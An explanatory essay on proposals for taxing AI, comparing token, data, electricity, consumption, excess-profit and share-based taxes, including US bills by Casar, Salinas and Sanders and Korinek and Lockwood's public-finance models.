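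Payroll becomes a worse factor in the formula as AI replaces staff. Suppose a bank makes a profit of 3 billion and has 20 per cent of its payroll in a country where it runs call centres, and payroll makes up a third of the formula. The payroll factor then entitles the country to tax 200 million of the profit. If the bank replaces the call centres with an AI system, the country loses that 200 million from its corporate tax base, as well as the income tax on the wages. With a sales formula, the country's share would stay the same, and the country could tax part of any extra profit if the bank had customers there.

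## The view that data, computing or AI output should be taxed by quantity

A tax on profit collects nothing from an AI developer that makes a loss, and a tax on revenue collects nothing from a free chatbot without advertisements. But the chatbot still uses electricity and computing time, and the length of its answers can be measured. Governments could tax one of these quantities even when users pay nothing, just as they already tax cigarettes and fuel by quantity.

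Suppose the tax is 50 cents per million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) and each user of a free chatbot uses 500,000 tokens a month. The chatbot company would owe $3 a year per user, or $30 million for 10 million users who pay it nothing. The tax can also cover AI that a business runs for itself. A bank that runs a model on its own computers would owe the same 50 cents per million tokens as one that buys answers from an AI company.

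The difficulty with taxing by quantity is that a count does not measure value. Also, several proposals that politicians describe as quantity taxes are actually percentages of a price.

### Charging for each person tracked

In February 2021 New York state senator Liz Krueger introduced a tax on companies that collect data about the state's residents. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the tax law* (2021) would charge companies by the number of residents whose data they collect. They would owe nothing on the first million people, 5 cents a month for each of the next million, and rising rates after that. The Business Council of New York State (2021), which opposed the bill, puts the top rate at $2.25 million a month plus 50 cents for each person above 10 million.

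A platform with data on 12 million New Yorkers would therefore pay $3.25 million a month, or $39 million a year, even if it charged them nothing. JD Supra, a legal publisher, likens the plan to a "head tax". Krueger offered it as an alternative to taxes on digital advertising, which looked vulnerable to the federal law that companies have used against Maryland's tax.

Counting people is easier than valuing their data, but a tax based on that count treats very different companies alike. The Business Council objects that the tax would apply even to a company that uses data only to serve its own customers. A pharmacy chain that keeps records to fill prescriptions would owe as much as an advertising network that tracks the same number of people online.

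Krueger's bill has never become law. Legislators reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025, and Legiplex's *New York Senate Bill S04489* (2025) lists no action after the latest version went to committee in February 2025.

A data tax can be meant either to protect privacy by reducing data collection or to raise money. These aims conflict because the tax raises less money when companies respond by collecting less data. Remarks published by Marquette Law School (2025) similarly distinguish a robot tax, which mainly raises revenue, from a data tax, which is partly a form of regulation.

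The purpose of New York's bill is to raise money for state services, according to the sponsor's memo in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the tax law* (2023). The design fits that purpose, because a company that already holds someone's browsing history pays nothing extra for adding their location. The company can reduce its tax only by dropping people altogether. For a platform with more than 10 million people, that makes sense when a person's data earns it less than 50 cents a month.

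A tax per gigabyte would encourage companies to hold less data on each person, but mostly less video. At 10 cents per gigabyte, a user who uploads 50 gigabytes of holiday films costs the platform $5. Ten years of that user's searches, which may reveal an illness or a debt, take up far less than a gigabyte and cost almost nothing. To protect privacy, the tax would have to charge more for sensitive data or for data that companies keep for a long time. Officials would then have to judge the data again, which a quantity tax was supposed to avoid.

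### Fixed charges and shares of revenue

Several prominent Americans have called for a token tax, but they mean two different things by it. Some would charge a fixed sum per token, while others would take a percentage of what the AI company earns, which would leave free chats untaxed.

In May 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed that commercial AI companies pay a fixed tax per token. Digital Today reports his rate as less than 50 cents per million tokens.

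Tom Steyer, then running for governor of California, published a similar plan that month, *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026). In it he promised to ask voters to approve a tax of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large technology companies process. The money would go into a state wealth fund for infrastructure, housing and public services. He didn't specify the fraction. If the unit is a token, a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, 200 times Cuban's rate. His campaign told Bloomberg Government that the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026).

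In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the term "token tax" to mean a share of revenue. He suggested to Axios that perhaps 3 per cent of what an AI company makes each time someone uses a model could go to the government. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, instead mentions taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax as ways to pay for income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

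Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, favours a larger share. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo was willing to pay 10 per cent. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes collecting the money first and deciding later how to spend it on displaced workers.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three Oxford researchers, make the fullest academic case in *Position*. They argue that governments depend on taxing labour but treat AI as capital, even when it does a worker's job, which gives firms a tax reason to prefer AI. Their proposed tax is also a percentage of the price. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would pay 10 cents when a customer's tokens cost $1. Small AI companies and businesses that use AI to produce something else would be exempt. Each country would tax what its own residents use, so countries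 without AI companies or data centres would also receive revenue.

### The House bill

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill for a token tax on 6 August 2026. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) went to two House committees and will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, a company pays the larger of two amounts under the tax. One is 2 per cent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes, and the other is 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services plus certain dealings with affiliated companies. These rates apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is 5 per cent or lower, and they rise with unemployment above that.

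All the money would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, local governments, schools and charities to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training.

The tax is not charged per token, despite its name. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reproduces part of an interview in which Casar said he included both measures so that companies could not cut their tax by redefining a token.

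The market-value measure could still reach free services. Suppose a company earns $10 billion from tokens it sells at market prices and gives away tokens worth another $8 billion. Two per cent of $18 billion is $360 million, while 3 per cent of its revenue is only $300 million, so the free tokens add $60 million to its tax. If they were worth less than $5 billion, they would add nothing. This depends on the wording, however. PRIA refers to tokens that a company processes, but *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to tokens that companies sell, which would leave out free chats.

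Market value works better for AI than it did for social networks. Nobody sells Facebook accounts, so Italy has to value them at what they cost to provide. AI companies sell tokens, often from the same model that free users get, and they publish the price.

| Proposal | What the company pays | Works without a price? |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Yes |
| Steyer | An unstated fraction of a cent per unit of data | Yes |
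| Casar's House bill | 2 per cent of tokens' market value, or 3 per cent of revenue if higher | Only by estimating a price for free use |
| Amodei in 2025 | About 3 per cent of revenue | No |
| Weinberg | 10 per cent of token charges | No |
| Irwin and colleagues | A percentage of the bill, on final consumers' use only | No |

### Why a fixed charge is hard to set

Token prices vary widely between models. Cuban's maximum tax of 50 cents per million tokens would be 5 per cent of the price of a model that costs $10 per million and 200 per cent of the price of one that costs 25 cents.

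In the earlier example, a firm stopped paying accountants 100,000 a year and spent 10,000 on AI instead. The next table shows the tax it would owe, in dollars, if it spent the whole 10,000 on tokens.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens bought | Tax at 50 cents per million | Tax as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 billion | $500 | 5 per cent |
| $2.50 | 4 billion | $2,000 | 20 per cent |
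| $0.25 | 40 billion | $20,000 | 200 per cent |

At the top price, the tax replaces very little of the revenue that the accountants' wages used to yield. At the bottom price, it triples the firm's AI bill, even though the firm has replaced the same accountants. A fixed charge also favours expensive models. The $10 model costs 40 times as much per token as the 25-cent one before tax, but 14 times as much after it.

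Tokens also differ in value to the user. David Friedman, whose criticisms appear in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), notes that a million tokens may be spam or a valuable legal analysis. He also argues that prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. If a $10 price fell that fast, it would be 5 cents after a year, and a 50-cent charge would have risen from 5 per cent of the price to 1,000 per cent. The newsletter describes token prices as rising in May 2026, so the trend depends on which models people are buying. Whether prices rise or fall, a fixed charge becomes a different share of the price without a vote.

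Irwin and colleagues would set different rates for different families of models. If the tax were 50 cents on the $10 model and 1.25 cents on the 25-cent model, it would be 5 per cent of the price of each. Officials would need to follow price lists to keep it at 5 per cent, and the charge would then in effect be a percentage tax. Unlike an ordinary percentage tax, it could still apply to free chats, as long as the AI company sold the same model to someone.

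The three researchers also argue that tokens are a better tax base than computing work, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic sums a chip performs. If a developer halves the FLOPs behind a 1,000-token answer, a FLOP tax on it halves, though the answer replaces as much human work as before. The researchers say a token tax would stay the same, which is true of a fixed charge per token but not necessarily of the percentage tax they propose. If the developer passes on the saving and halves its price, a 10 per cent tax on the price halves too.

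### Who counts the tokens

A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, determines what counts as a token, so two models can count different numbers of tokens in the same sentence. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, told Bloomberg Government that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." The count also varies by language. Friedman says Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many. A fixed tax per token could therefore be ten times higher on the same chatbot answer for a speaker of one of those languages.

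A company could also redesign its tokenizer to fit more text into each token and pay less tax on the same answer. Irwin and colleagues don't mind this much, because they expect better tokenizers to save energy. They are more worried about languages and suggest separate rates for them. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, written before the bill, Casar (2026) wanted the tax to measure both tokens and computing power so that companies could not profit by changing only one.

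Many models also write out intermediate steps that the user never sees. These hidden reasoning tokens can make up much of the computing behind an answer, and a company might charge customers for them but leave them out of its tax return. Tax officials could check paid use against customers' invoices, but free chats have no invoices, so officials would have the least evidence where a fixed charge would be most useful.

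Casar's reply is that AI companies already measure usage in order to bill their largest customers. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies whose computers run the models check the counts, in three stages:

1. The cloud company estimates the tokens from what goes into the model and what comes out.
2. If it cannot do so reliably, officials charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea borrowed from oil states such as Norway.
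3. If that fails too, auditors inspect how the model produced its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so a tax introduced now would need full inspections. Some AI companies own the data centres they use. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on the combined company, but it would then be checking itself.

A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines has no outside cloud company to report its use. Taxing this use would be the main advantage of a quantity tax over VAT, which misses what a firm supplies to itself. Yet Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices, to avoid holding back innovation. Casar's bill would tax a company that deploys an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. A tax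 office would have to decide whether a firm that hires fewer people next year has used the model to cut those costs. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, with monitoring built into the hardware. That is a lot of surveillance for a tax, and it would miss small models on ordinary computers.

The AI company's servers may also be abroad. Friedman argues that a tax on American providers works as a subsidy for foreign ones. This objection applies mainly to taxes based on the provider's location. A token tax could instead be based on the customer's location, as EU VAT on electronic services is. Enforcing it against a foreign company that serves Americans for free would be harder, because there is no payment to trace.

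### Taxing what businesses use to produce things

Firms use most of the tokens they buy to make other goods and services, and economists have long objected to taxing such inputs. The objection comes from a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that, under certain conditions, governments should tax what households consume but not what firms use in production.

Suppose a firm can check its invoices with staff for 100 or with AI for 95. A 10 per cent tax on the AI raises its cost to 104.50, so the firm uses staff. The work now costs 5 more, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the firm's finished product could have raised money without changing how the firm worked.

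A tax on inputs also builds up at each stage of production, as the sawmill's did. Suppose an AI developer sells tokens for 100 to a software company, which uses them to make a legal research tool that it sells for 300. Under a 3 per cent revenue tax, the two companies pay 3 and 9, a total of 4 per cent of the final price. A developer that made the tool itself would pay only 9. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) makes the same point about drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which would all become more expensive.

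Casar said in an interview that he prefers a tax on AI use to one on profits because profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a use tax would grow with automation. It would also raise money before AI companies became profitable. He calls slowing down the companies that adopt AI "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers more time to adjust.

A better reply is that taxes already favour AI. If staff cost the firm 100, including 8 in payroll tax, and AI costs 95, the firm chooses AI even though staff are cheaper before tax, at 92. A 10 per cent tax on AI would raise its cost to 104.5, and the firm would choose staff again. Albrecht accepts that American taxes favour machines but would correct that directly instead of adding a tax on machines. Cutting payroll tax would do so, but it would also reduce the revenue that governments fear losing.

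The right correction depends on the job, so a rate that suits one firm can be wrong for another. If the staff had cost 96 before payroll tax and 104 after it, the AI would have been cheaper even without the payroll tax, but the same 10 per cent tax would still have led the firm to use staff.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, turn the objection into a test for each kind of AI tax. They ask whether it falls on something people consume or on equipment that firms invest in:

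- A robot tax, for instance a yearly charge on each machine, discourages investment. So does a compute tax on chips or data centres.
- A tax on robot services, such as home cleaning, falls on consumption and suits the period when AI is replacing workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces.
- A token tax does the same if it applies only to final users, and governments could collect it through VAT or sales tax.

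Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version for general readers, compares a compute tax with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would reconsider if autonomous AI systems came to own and reinvest much of the economy's wealth, because little of that would show up as human consumption. Taxes on robots and computing would then become a main source of revenue. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

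They allow one exception in the meantime. When redistributing income is costly, a tax on technology that replaces workers can encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead. They add that such a tax stops being useful once human labour has lost most of its value.

The token tax proposals differ on whether companies or consumers should pay. Steyer would tax corporations and spare consumers, and Casar's article asked for higher rates on large companies. Irwin and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, would tax consumers and spare companies, so the firm that replaced its accountants would owe no token tax.

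If businesses are exempt, the tax applies only to people's own use of AI. In Europe, VAT already covers their subscriptions, so a fixed charge would newly cover only free chats and models that people run at home. At $3 a year per free user, it would fill a gap in VAT and raise a modest amount of revenue. In the United States, extending state sales taxes to chatbots would cover paid use, and a charge on free use could be added to that.

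### Electricity, chips and data centres

Physical things are easier to count than tokens. In October 2026, Ramzanali listed 34 ways to tax AI, without recommending any single option. Ten are taxes on data centres and two are taxes on chips, but only some of these are taxes on quantity. Electricity, water and emissions can be metered, whereas a property tax requires a valuation and a tax on data centres' gross receipts requires a price.

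A tax on quantity can cover computing that a company supplies to itself, which a tax on receipts may miss. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing committee, proposed a gross receipts tax on data-centre operators in August 2026. A company that rents out its computers has receipts to tax, but one that uses its own data centre to run a free chatbot may have no receipts from it unless the law assigns a value to that use. An electricity tax would apply to both companies.

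Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill that Andrea Salinas, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, introduced in August 2026. It would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. A 100-megawatt site running at full power all year would pay about $8.8 million.

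| Tax on | What it reaches without a price | Evidence for the tax office | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Free chats, and firms' own models if officials can monitor them | AI and cloud companies' records | New tokenizers, foreign providers |
| Computing work | Free chats, firms' own models and the training of new models | Cloud companies' records | More efficient models, foreign data centres |
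| Chips | Whatever the owner uses the chip for | Sales and customs records | Keeping old chips longer, installing new ones abroad |
| Electricity | All computing at large sites | Meter readings | Smaller sites, foreign data centres |

The electricity tax is the easiest of these taxes to measure, but it does not single out AI. Data centres also handle email, bank payments and video, all taxed at the same rate. A firm that replaces its accountants with a model on an office computer pays nothing extra. A tax on chips could reach that firm if it bought new equipment, but the amount would depend on the chip, not on how much work it did. Albrecht asks whether a tax on computing should also count chips that draw video games. He expects any definition to be either so narrow that firms avoid it or so broad that it covers everything with a processor.

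Electricity is also a weak base for replacing lost taxes on work. Under the Salinas plan, a $30,000 chip that draws 1 kilowatt all year would add $87.60 to its owner's annual bill. Over four years, that is about 1 per cent of the chip's price. The tax would hardly slow AI down, and the $1.76 billion it would raise is about a thousandth of the $1.8 trillion that the Congressional Budget Office expects from US payroll taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Raising the rate a hundredfold would not bring in a hundred times as much, because companies would build elsewhere. Albrecht quotes Korinek himself as saying that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money".

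Quantity taxes make more sense where the quantity itself does harm. If a data centre's water use drains a town's supply, a charge per litre makes the operator pay for that harm, and the government can set the charge without knowing what the AI's answers are worth. Korinek and Lockwood support taxes on this kind of harm in general. An electricity tax targets harm less precisely, because a site that runs on wind power pays as much as one that burns gas for the same amount of electricity. An emissions tax would charge the gas-powered site more.

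American governments give data centres tax breaks in many places. Ramzanali points to state sales tax exemptions, local property tax reductions and a federal rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Wyden wants to end that federal deduction for data centres. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute would start by removing the industry's subsidies, and predicts that companies would build the data centres anyway. The Tax Foundation defends the immediate deduction as a neutral rule for all investment and warns that ending it only for data centres could send them abroad. Electricity, water and emissions taxes in one country carry the same risk, since a chatbot can answer an American's question from a data centre in Canada.

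## The view that consumption, excess profits or company shares should be the base

A tax on free chatbot answers would require counting them. Governments could instead leave free exchanges untaxed and tax the value later, when it is easier to find. Economists and politicians have proposed taxing people's spending, companies' excess profit and company shares. A spending tax would reach the people who make money from a free service when they eventually spend some of it. An excess profit tax would apply if the company earned more profit than its investors needed. A tax on shares could raise money sooner, because a company's shares may rise long before it earns any profit.

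### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood consider two stages of AI development. In the first, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. This stage is a problem for governments because they depend on taxing work. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour.

The two economists work out the most that a tax on wages could raise. Let L be labour's share of national income, and ε the percentage by which people cut their work when their take-home pay falls by 1 per cent. The maximum, as a share of national output, is L/(1+εL). If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 per cent of income, the limit is 46 per cent of output. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, the limit is 18 per cent. The United States now collects about 25 per cent of its output in taxes of all kinds, so at that point no wage tax could replace them.

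Everyone who spends pays a consumption tax, whether their money came from wages or investments. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant 25 per cent tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. It also doesn't penalise saving. Under this tax, someone with 100 can buy goods worth 80 today. If she saves the 100 at 5 per cent interest, she can buy goods worth 84 next year, 5 per cent more. A 20 per cent tax on her interest would cut that return to 4 per cent.

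Replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so Korinek and Lockwood would return some of the money as equal payments to everyone. Governments could also tax each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with the amount.

As with a token tax, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that households buy but not AI that firms use as an input. They consider digital services taxes suitable, but they have in mind taxes on fees that consumers pay. The British and French versions apply mostly to advertising and sales commissions, which are largely business costs, so they fit the proposal poorly.

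Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, sees a shift to consumption taxes as a smaller change than Korinek and Lockwood do, because most rich countries already have VAT and Americans can deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income. He worries more about the workers AI displaces, and doubts that equal payments would be enough to help them. He suggests large negative tax rates that top up people's earnings, to encourage meaningful work that pays little today.

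### When the consumption is free

A consumption tax collects nothing from a free chat, but it may still collect revenue when the user spends the money saved. If a family replaces a 200-euro tutor with a free chatbot and spends the 200 euros on restaurant meals, the state collects VAT on the meals. But the tutor now has 200 euros less to spend, so total VAT revenue depends on total household spending.

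A higher tax rate would also strengthen the tax advantage of free services that Thimmesch describes. A subscription that costs 10 euros before tax would cost the user 13.75 euros at a rate of 37.5 per cent, compared with 12 euros at 20 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood note that the economic damage from such distortions tends to grow with the square of the tax rate. By that rule, an increase from 20 to 37.5 per cent would make the damage about three and a half times as large.

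Their remedy is to charge more tax on things people use together with the untaxed product. For free AI, that could mean a higher rate on phones, computers or broadband. But people use phones for many other things, and the tax would also fall on those who pay for their chatbot. Weinzierl is not convinced that such fine-tuning would be worth the trouble.

A consumption tax is also slow to reach the owners of a free service. A founder whose shares rise by a billion euros pays no consumption tax on the gain until she spends it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect almost all income to go to capital, such as computers and robots, once AI can do every essential task. They conclude that only policies aimed at ownership of this capital or the income from it would then reduce inequality. Korinek and Lockwood put more weight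 on consumption taxes because owners in their model eventually spend their wealth.

### Taxing profit above the normal return

Suppose investors will put 100 into a project only if it earns at least 8 a year, because they can earn 8 elsewhere at the same risk. Anything above 8 is economic rent. The table compares a 50 per cent tax on the whole return with the same tax on only the part above 8.

| Yearly return on 100 | Investors keep, if the tax covers everything | Investors keep, if the tax covers only the part above 8 |
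|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 19 |
| 12 | 6, so they don't invest | 10 |
| 9 | 4.50, so they don't invest | 8.50 |

A tax on excess profits, or rent, doesn't stop any project that investors would have funded without it, so in theory its rate could be close to 100 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can copy and monopoly profits as possible sources of rent in an AI economy. If free users' data gives a search engine an advantage that rivals can't match, the tax applies to the resulting profit without anyone having to value the data.

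Ordinary corporate tax already comes close to exempting the normal return, because companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment. In some countries, a company can deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, which can turn the tax into a subsidy.

An excess-profits tax applies a higher rate to profits above a set return. In the United States, the Tax Policy Center mentions taxes on AI companies' windfall profits, and Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund could draw on the industry's profits or revenue, although the Tax Foundation notes that his plan doesn't specify the tax.

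Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes an international version, which would raise the Pillar Two minimum for the largest and most profitable multinationals, perhaps from 15 to 25 per cent, and let each country choose its own rates for smaller companies. The group roughly estimates that this would raise at least $400 billion a year in extra revenue. It admits that companies would try to split themselves up or shift profits, and that the plan needs more cooperation than governments have now.

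A large profit does not always include rent, however. A carmaker that earns $10 billion on $200 billion of capital makes a 5 per cent return, which probably includes no rent. A software company that earns $100 million on $200 million of capital makes a 50 per cent return. A tax whose rate rises with total profit would fall on the carmaker and miss the software company.

### Telling rent from a reward for risk

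High profits may also make up for failures elsewhere. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI developers. Nine fail and the tenth pays back $1.1 billion. The investors have earned 10 per cent on their $1 billion, which is not much for such a gamble. But the tax office sees a company that returned eleven times what investors put in. A 50 per cent tax on its gain above 8 per cent takes $496 million, which leaves the investors with $604 million of their $1 billion, so they would not fund another ten.

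Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax that avoids this in theory. Companies deduct their whole investment immediately, get no deduction for interest, and receive a refund when they make a loss. If a $1 billion investment returns $1.1 billion and the tax rate is 50 per cent, the government in effect pays $500 million of the investment and later receives $550 million of the return. The investors put in the other $500 million and get back the other $550 million, so they still earn 10 per cent.

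The difficulty is refunding losses. At a 50% tax rate, an AI developer that lost $10 billion in a year would receive $5 billion from the government. Most governments only let companies set losses against later profits, which doesn't help a company that closes. Officials would also have to avoid treating assets that are expensive to create as if their supply were fixed. A dataset may look unique because one company paid a great deal to assemble it, and a heavy tax on the profit from it would discourage others from building such datasets.

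### Taking shares instead of cash

A company's share price reflects the profit that investors expect. If they expect an AI developer to earn nothing for four years and then $50 billion a year, and they want a return of 10 per cent, its shares are worth about $340 billion today. Corporate tax collects nothing from it yet, but a fund that owned half of the company would hold shares worth about $170 billion. The price also includes any profit investors expect from free users who later subscribe or see advertisements.

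In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders adopted the idea in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill he introduced on 18 June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the computing equipment for them or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion, and someone who owned 10 per cent would then own 5 per cent.

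Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would give each American more than $1,000. The office says that companies, not the government, would bear the loss if share prices fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would not lose invested money, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and its yearly payments would shrink. Payments from Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

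The payments also need cash, and a company that makes losses usually pays no dividends. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, suggest that the fund could sell some shares regularly, or that the government could borrow against them. They don't expect the sales to weaken the public's influence, but a fund that sold 5 per cent of its holding every year would own only about 30 per cent of each company after a decade.

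### New investment

Sanders calls the tax one-time, but it would also apply to every share a company issued later, including shares given to staff. Otherwise a company could shrink the fund's stake by issuing shares to others.

Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. It has to give the fund an equal number of shares for free. If the data centre adds $10 billion to the company's value, private owners hold $55 billion. The new investors' shares must be worth the $10 billion they paid, so the original private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. The original private owners break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice what it cost.

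Korinek and Lockwood favor public shareholding partly because it need not discourage investment. This clause would discourage investment and push AI companies to borrow instead of selling shares. Congress could protect the fund's stake with less harm to investment by letting the fund buy half of each new issue at the price other investors pay.

### Legal and valuation objections

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the bill violates the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes need not be in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. That is a good precedent for payment in kind, but a weaker one for a tax that takes half a company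 and the votes that come with it.

There may be a second constitutional obstacle. Two law professors, Schizer and Calabresi, argue that a wealth tax is a "direct tax", according to TaxProf Blog's *Wealth Taxes Under The Constitution*. Each state's share of the revenue would then have to match its share of the population, however few wealthy people lived there. In *Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, Brooks and Gamage answer that Congress could write a fallback that divides the tax this way and compensates poorer states. Neither article is about Sanders's bill, which labels its charge an excise on AI activity. A court might accept that label, but the amount of the tax depends on the company's shares, not its activity.

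Valuation is less of a problem than for most taxes on wealth. Half of the shares is half of the company whatever they are worth, so nobody has to value them to collect the tax. The Treasury would need a value only to calculate the 5 per cent payout, and could use market prices or, for private companies, the latest sale or an appraisal.

But the valuation problem returns for companies that do more than AI. The bill gives them 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. A search company that uses AI to write summaries above its results would have to decide which engineers, data centres and debts belong to the AI business, and its owners would gain by leaving the most valuable parts out.

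Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that companies would move abroad. Under the bill, an American AI company that became foreign through a merger would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, unless it had substantial business in its new country. This rule deals with moves on paper, but it would not stop someone from founding a new AI company abroad.

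### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose the fund's representatives on company boards. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four members could belong to one party. The board representatives would have to promote goals such as worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, even when these conflict with the company's financial interests.

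Supporters see this as the point of the bill, since a cash tax gives the public no say over AI. The Volokh Conspiracy calls it dangerous government control of a vital industry. The aims also conflict, because a board that accepts lower profits for the sake of safety lowers the value of the fund. The fund would also own half of every large competitor, so it would gain if they competed less, even though the bill forbids the commission to coordinate them.

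Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Like Casar's token tax, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

### Voluntary stakes and public funds

The general idea of a public stake in AI companies has support beyond the left. In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, Moon (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to a US public fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that President Trump and Altman were working on a voluntary scheme.

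They object that a voluntary stake would probably carry no votes, and that a later administration could give it up. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict between the government's roles as regulator and shareholder. Sanders's fund would face the same conflict on a larger scale. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

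A windfall clause commits an AI company in advance to share exceptional gains. The company might pledge a fifth of any yearly profit above $100 billion. This resembles an excess-profits tax, except that the company chooses the threshold and the rate. A company can easily make this pledge while such profits look remote, so its value depends on someone's power to enforce it later.

A government can also buy shares through a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund such as Norway's. This raises no takings problem, but the share price already includes the profit that investors expect. The public gains more than an ordinary investment return only if AI does better than the market expected. Korinek and Lockwood value such a fund mainly as insurance, because its shares would probably rise when revenue from wage taxes fell.

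Governments could also give the shares to individuals, an idea known as universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues warn that ownership would become concentrated again unless people were barred from selling or accumulating these holdings. They prefer universal basic capital to a fixed basic income because its payments grow with the capital stock.

An American fund would do nothing for a country that imports its AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models such a country, with Britain in mind, whose firms pay licence fees for foreign AI. Corporate, robot and token taxes mostly miss the rent in these fees. The country can tax it only through a levy on revenue earned there, such as a digital services tax, or a withholding tax on the fees paid abroad. The simulation fixes the rent at about an eighth of output, a figure Wossnig considers cautious, and its results depend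 on assumptions like this.

### When AI systems absorb the output

Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is more speculative. AI systems would produce most goods and services and use up much of what they produced, by building data centres and power plants that serve no human customer. Revenue from wage taxes would already have shrunk, and taxes on human consumption would not cover most of the economy. A company run by AI could reinvest nearly everything and report little profit, so it would owe little corporate tax. The government would have to tax the AI's capital directly.

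The model treats setting the tax rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. An AI system owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its output on its own aims, the government takes a fixed share of what is left, and the rest becomes next year's capital. People live on the tax revenue. A higher rate gives them more now but leaves less capital to grow.

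Suppose capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year before tax. A 20 per cent tax on the 120 takes 24 and leaves 96, while a 4 per cent tax takes 4.80 and leaves 115.20. If the growth and tax rates stay the same, the lower rate raises more each year from the tenth year on, and in the twentieth year it raises about 71, compared with 11 at the higher rate.

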